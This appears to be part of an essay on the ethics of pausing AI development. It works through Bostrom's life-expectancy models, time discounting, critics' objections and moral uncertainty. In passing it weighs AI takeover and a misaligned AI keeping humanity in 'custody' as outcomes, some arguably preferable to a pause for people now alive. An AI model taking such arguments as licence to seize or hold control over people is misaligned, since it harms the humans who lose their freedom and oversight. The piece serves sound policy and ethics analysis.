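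People living under a freeze would find it hard to tell whether the loss had become permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that anyone assessing a collapse would have to decide which functions matter, measure how far they have declined, and say what would count as restoring them. A frozen society that had closed its chip factories could test some of this by rebuilding one every generation, running it for a year and closing it again. Each attempt would show whether people still knew how to do it and would train another generation. A failure after fifty years would be an expensive setback, but a failure after five hundred might mean that permission to resume was of little use.

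## When only living people count, or later value counts for less

So far, a century-long pause has seemed to lose almost nothing, because everyone who would live after it has been counted in full, whoever they are and however late they live. Many people would not count them this way. Some think nobody has a duty to people who may never exist, so a delay is bad mainly for those who die before it ends. Others think a benefit matters less the later it comes. On either view, a long pause can lose most of what a permanent freeze would, and being able to end the pause is worth much less.

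### Bostrom's 2003 remarks on the living

Bostrom's 2003 paper on the cost of delay ends by considering utilitarians who care about benefiting people who exist, not about adding more people. In principle, they also care about people who will exist later. In practice this makes little difference, because almost any large decision changes who has children and when, and a different sperm and egg make a different person. Someone born in 2126 after a century's pause would have no grounds to complain about it, since they would never have existed without it. Bostrom makes an exception for fetuses, who may already be developing into particular people.

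If nobody alive today will live to see the settlement of space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom thought this a disaster on the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outrank everything else. But he also thought technology forecasts were so unreliable that nobody should put the chance that some living people will benefit from space below about 1%. If those people could use its resources to expand their minds and live for perhaps billions of subjective years, even a 1% chance would be worth a great deal.

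People alive today would benefit from future technology only if humanity survives and they live long enough to see it. Bostrom says a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, but someone who counts only the living has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age first.

### The 2026 model

More than twenty years later, Bostrom put numbers on that choice. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability p of killing everyone at once, launching now rather than never raises life expectancy when

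(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since 170,000 people die every day as things are.

The threshold depends mostly on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%, or to 67% if those lives were also twice as good. Bostrom also allows for people who value an extra decade less when they already have centuries ahead of them. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either kill them or double the time they have left. He models this reluctance by assuming that a life's value rises with its length to the power 0.74, a figure fitted to studies of health choices. Under that assumption the coin flip is not worth taking, but the threshold falls only to about 93%, in a calculation that leaves out discounting.

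Waiting for safety research changes the answer more. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year. In Bostrom's results, people facing a 5% risk should launch at once, those facing 20% should wait eight months, and those facing 50% should wait just over nine years. The last two groups launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%. This is Binder's rule from the earlier discussion, but it uses each person's ordinary 2.5% annual risk of dying instead of the risk that a disaster kills everyone. In that discussion, people who cared about the whole future waited until the launch risk was about 1%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole.

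Bostrom sums up the results of his more detailed models as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In these models, safety research goes fastest just after an AI is ready to launch, so the best plan for people alive today is often to reach that point quickly and pause there for months or a few years.

A century's pause does very badly if only people now alive count. In the earlier example, where a century's research cut the launch risk from 20% to 5%, waiting was better on the total view, by 0.89 to 0.80. But in Bostrom's model, resuming at once gives people now alive an average of 1,120 more years of life, while waiting gives them about 140.

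### What a pause already loses

The same model shows how much of a permanent freeze's damage a temporary one does. Suppose people can resume safely whenever the freeze ends. A freeze of T years gives each living person an average of

40 × (1 − exp(−T/40)) + 1,400 × exp(−T/40)

more years, because a fraction exp(−T/40) of them outlive it. Without any freeze they would have had 1,400, so the freeze takes away 1,360 × (1 − exp(−T/40)). A permanent freeze takes away 1,360. Dividing one by the other gives

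share of the permanent loss = 1 − exp(−T/40).

That is the fraction of living people who die before the freeze ends. It is 22% if the freeze lasts 10 years, 71% if it lasts 50 and 92% if it lasts 100. The 1,400 years cancel out, so the result would be the same if superintelligence added only a few extra decades.

Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year is a simplification that overstates deaths during short pauses. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. About 8% of living people would therefore die during a ten-year pause and lose their chance of a much longer life, rather than 22%. With Bostrom's rate, a ten-year pause that removed a 20% launch risk entirely would still shorten the average life slightly, from 1,120 years to about 1,100. With the actual rate, it would lengthen the average life to about 1,300 years. For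 long pauses, the constant rate understates deaths, because almost nobody now alive would survive a century without better medicine.

A century's pause would lose 92% of the value at stake for people alive today, and a permanent freeze would lose all of it, so being able to resume after a century is worth only 8% of that value to them. Being able to resume after ten years is worth 78%. If a freeze has a 1% chance of ending each year, the expected loss is 2.5/(2.5 + 1), or 71%. At Ord's rate of delay, the expected loss from the same freeze is 1 part in 50 million.

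If people alive in 2126 also counted only the living, being able to end the freeze would matter as much to them as launching now matters to us. The existing-people view gives their interests no weight today but full weight a century later, so a treaty's founders could reasonably neglect to include a way to end the freeze, even though their great-grandchildren would badly need one.

The loss also depends on whether medicine stops advancing. A complete freeze would hold death rates where they are, but a pause confined to AI might not. If people's yearly chance of dying fell to a tenth of the model's 2.5%, a 100-year pause would lose 22%, as much as a ten-year pause loses at 2.5%. Bostrom similarly argues that if researchers were about to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for superintelligence with less risk of dying than they now face in ten. He doubts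 that medical advances would lower death rates so quickly just as advanced AI arrives, because trials take years and treatments take longer to reach everyone.

### Custody with good medicine

An AI that kept people captive might also keep them healthy. If its medicine gave people now alive 1,400 years each, that would be about nine times the average of roughly 150 years they would get from a century's pause followed by a perfectly safe launch. On a view that counts only the years of people now alive, permanent captivity could be much better than a pause.

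Bostrom comes close to this conclusion. The probabilities in his model are probabilities of extinction, but he notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. The highest tolerable chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence could therefore be above 97%, and "plausibly as high as 100%" on his assumptions.

This depends on what the extra years are like. Custody would lose its advantage over the pause if a year in it were worth less than about a ninth of a year in freedom. If life in custody were worse than death, living longer would make things worse. Some of the paper's readers raised that possibility, because a person who got an AI to obey them alone could use it to dominate everyone else indefinitely. They thought nearly succeeding at alignment was more likely to lead to this than to extinction. The paper's models can't represent it, because the worst outcome in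 them is death.

### Objections

The objection that best shows the model's weakness builds on a footnote in which Bostrom says that p can stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills, not only for the chance that it kills everyone. One reader pointed out that, by the model's arithmetic, a launch would then be worth it even if it were certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the other 3% got 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they have now, but nearly everyone would find such a launch monstrous.

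The reader then argued that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble worse than the killing, because the 3% who survive the killing could rebuild, while a failed gamble leaves nobody. So anyone who rejects the killing should reject the gamble too. The difficulty remains at lower risks. If the launch risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is after nearly nine years, when the risk is still 32%.

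Bostrom replied that he did not mean to call a 97% risk acceptable, only to show that life expectancy would rise at any lower risk. The simple model ignores how gains are distributed and how much people value extra centuries, though his later models include some of this. He also thinks there may be reasons to treat actively killing people differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. A lottery over who dies would give people equal chances but leave a few with everything and the rest with nothing, and some egalitarians care about outcomes as well as chances. These are good reasons to reject the killing, but they all come from outside the model, which counts only years of life. If we allow such considerations, some may also count against the gamble.

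Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that ordinary people want more than a long and pleasant life. They want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. He also said that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides and the patient's own wishes are not considered.

Bostrom had considered some of these wishes. Old people who love their grandchildren might prefer a later launch, but young people love their parents and grandparents, who can't wait long, so he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand their world, which most hardly understand now. He said a wish for humanity to survive belongs in an analysis of the whole future, which he has put off and may never write. He added that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that people can work out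 the tradeoffs without settling who should decide.

Leaving out the wish for humanity to survive makes a large difference. One reader suggested testing this by letting people give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, then on Bostrom's formula purely self-interested people would wait eight months and launch at a risk of 19%. People who gave up a tenth would wait about eleven years and launch at 6%, so even a modest concern for later generations would cut the risk to about a third.

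Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes much the same complaint about people's wishes, though he credits Bostrom with shaping his own views on AI. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks that overriding them for their own good would be paternalism, and that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence. This requirement would suit advocates of a pause, but it applies to them as well, because some people would die during a pause waiting for medicine that superintelligence might have brought, and nobody has asked for their consent.

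Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of writing a paper that reads as a case for haste while including a disclaimer to fall back on if anyone objects. Bostrom answers that he regards the existing-people view as only one part of a more complicated ethics, worth studying on its own, as his earlier papers studied the value of the whole future. The paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But its conclusions call surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating the condition, and its critics are right that readers could miss how much depends on that condition.

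Another reader thought the view that only living people count would have misled every earlier generation, since they too faced death within a few decades and could have gambled humanity on faint hopes of immortality. This shows that people who reasoned this way would never have counted us. It doesn't show that the present gamble is bad, because nobody had such a gamble to take until now.

Bostrom's readers disagreed about whether people care about posterity, which is partly an empirical question. Some cited climate targets set decades ahead and rules for storing nuclear waste over centuries as evidence that they do. Others replied that birth rates and savings suggest they don't, and that participants in a survey by Schubert and colleagues did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Bostrom thinks governments behave more like people who care about their living citizens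 than like people who care equally about everyone who might ever exist. Both sides could be right, since someone can care a good deal about humanity's survival and still spend nearly all their money on their family.

### Old and young, rich and poor

Living people don't all have the same interest in a pause. A 25-year-old American man has about a 4% chance of dying before he turns 45, so for his own sake he should welcome a 20-year pause that cut the risk from AI by 5 percentage points. His grandmother would probably not live long enough to benefit from the new medicine if there were such a pause. People who are poor, ill or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from an AI launch.

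Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many economists and philosophers would, favours an earlier launch. On the view that about seventy years make a full life and more add little, the best launch date would be much later, because the old would have almost nothing to gain and the young would have their seventy years to lose. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

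### Counting later value for less

People with a pure time preference care less about a benefit simply because it comes later. This is different from discounting a benefit because it may never arrive, or because the people who receive it will be richer. The calculation here already includes the chance that a disaster prevents a benefit, as h.

Suppose someone values all people, born or unborn, but counts each year's value for less at a steady yearly rate ρ. A freeze of T years pushes the whole future back by T years and so multiplies its worth by exp(−ρT). If life under the freeze adds little by comparison, then

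share of the permanent loss = 1 − exp(−ρT).

If later value is discounted at 0.1% a year, a century-long freeze loses about 10% of the future's value. The loss rises to about 63% at a rate of 1% and 95% at 3%. The table compares these losses with the earlier ones.

| Length of freeze | All future value, at Ord's rate | Living people only | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
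| 10 years | 1 in 500 million | 22% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 50 years | 1 in 100 million | 71% | 5% | 39% | 78% |
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million | 92% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | nearly 100% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Ord's rate works like a discount rate of 1 in 5 billion a year, so even a rate of 0.1% is five million times as high. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that some discounting would not change his conclusion, but with discounting, his general advice to put safety before speed holds only if the pause is short or the rate is very low. He would accept a delay of more than ten million years for a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk, but discounting shortens that to ten years at 0.1% a year, one year at 1%, and four months at 3%.

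Discounting also makes distant galaxies irrelevant. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, and at 0.1% a year, anything 100,000 years from now counts for less than 1 part in 10^43 of its value today. The 10^38 minds that Bostrom thought the supercluster might support would then matter less than one person alive now. Someone who discounts at this rate should hardly care whether an AI takes control of other stars. For them, a pause and custody differ mainly in when people can resume and how well they live in the meantime.

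One argument for discounting is that people borrow, spend and put off saving as if later years mattered less, and governments that ignored this would be overruling their citizens. But impatience about one's own life doesn't justify caring less about other people because they were born later. A better argument is that later generations will be so numerous that a society that gave them equal weight might have to give up nearly everything it has. Bostrom adds that if our actions could affect an infinite number of people, we can't compare outcomes by simply adding up their value, and he isn't sure that utilitarians can avoid some compromise over discounting.

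The usual argument against discounting is that when people live does not affect how much their lives matter. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life today outweighs about 22,000 lives a thousand years from now. At 3%, it outweighs about ten trillion. The 1% rate also implies that someone in the year 1026 would have been right to let 22,000 people die in our time to save one neighbour. Some people reply that everyone has stronger duties to those close to them, and that later generations are less close. That might justify caring more for grandchildren than for strangers, but someone living two thousand years from now is no more of a stranger to us than someone living a thousand years from now, so closeness gives no reason to keep discounting at a steady rate.

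These objections are strong against any discount rate high enough to make a century's pause a serious loss. They matter less for someone who discounts only their own future. Bostrom includes this kind of discounting in his models of living people, where it usually favours caution because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life. By his formula, discounting at 3% a year lowers the highest extinction risk worth running from 97% to about 44%. If the launch risk is 50% and research cuts it by only 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. But if life after the launch would be twice as good, people who discount their future want it sooner, and launching at once is best again.

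### What the case for delaying AI assumes

People often argue that AI should be delayed because lowering existential risk even slightly is worth far more than any likely delay would lose, and because a delay would lower the risk from AI by giving researchers more time. The first claim comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper. As the earlier debate between Barnett and his critics showed, total utilitarians can apply it to an AI takeover only if they have some reason to expect the AIs' civilisation to be worth less than ours.

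Without such a reason, the argument for a pause could rest instead on the people now alive, whom a takeover might kill. But a delay would harm them too. If a ten-year pause cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, it would lower their chance of being killed by one percentage point, but about 8% of them would die in the meantime of other causes that AI might have prevented. On this comparison, a pause is worthwhile for them only if it lowers the risk by roughly 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts. Some supporters of a pause expect a larger reduction, so the interests of living people alone can give them enough reason to support it, but their argument then depends on that forecast rather than on the size of the future.

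The argument could also rest on the survival of humanity itself. Critics find this odd in people who claim to be impartial, and compare them to a nationalist who values the nation above everyone who lives in it. They add that most people would choose another hundred years of utopia for everyone alive, followed by a peaceful end and a takeover by conscious aliens, over two years of misery followed by a new human population. This suggests that people don't care most about the species' survival, but the choice is too lopsided to show that they care little about it.

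Defenders of the argument answer, much as Shah did, that people have more in common with their descendants than with AIs. They also argue that generations have obligations to each other, since people inherit institutions and debts from their parents and pass them on, and that nobody alive has the right to give away the influence their children would have had. Others say that they value human survival for its own sake, and that every moral view has to start from something its holder values.

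The answer affects how bad custody is. Someone who cares about human survival for its own sake might think custody much better than extinction, since the species carries on, while someone who cares about passing on human institutions might think it nearly as bad as extinction.

### Being unsure between the views

Someone who finds each of these views plausible could try averaging them, weighted by how likely they think each is to be right. But a common scale is hard to find, as it was for the total and logarithmic views earlier. If the scale is years of life, 8 billion people who could each gain 1,360 years have about 10^13 years at stake. By Bostrom's cautious estimate, a supercluster settled for a billion years would hold 10^32 years of life. On that scale, even a one-in-a-billion chance that the total view is right would mean that the interests of the living hardly count.

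People now alive count for much more if both views are put on the same scale, with a permanent freeze at 0 and a safe launch today at 1. In the earlier example, waiting a century raises the outcome from 0.80 to 0.89 on the total view but lowers it from 0.79 to 0.07 for people now alive. Someone would have to be about 89% confident in the total view to prefer the century-long pause. If nothing else goes wrong, a ten-year pause that halved the risk, from 20% to 10%, would require only about 49% confidence with Bostrom's death rate. With the actual death rate, the ten-year pause is better on both views.

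Uncertainty about time preference is easier to average over, since we can compare any discount rate with none by using the value of a year today as the common unit. Someone who is 99% sure that the right rate is 1% a year, and 1% sure that we shouldn't discount at all, should count a life a million years away as about a hundredth of a life now. The far future would still dominate, because so many more people could live in it. Avoiding this conclusion requires being practically certain that discounting is right, or refusing to average.

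Bostrom mentions another approach, a "moral parliament", in which each view has seats in proportion to how likely it is to be right and its delegates bargain. Bargaining suits a disagreement about pausing because the two sides care about different things. Delegates for the total view care about the launch risk and whether a pause can end, and hardly at all about how long it lasts. Delegates for the living care mostly about how many people die while they wait. They could settle on a pause that covers only the most dangerous AI, leaves medicine free and puts a great deal of money into slowing ageing. If the treatments worked, fewer people would die during a longer pause, and delegates for the living could accept one in return for that funding.
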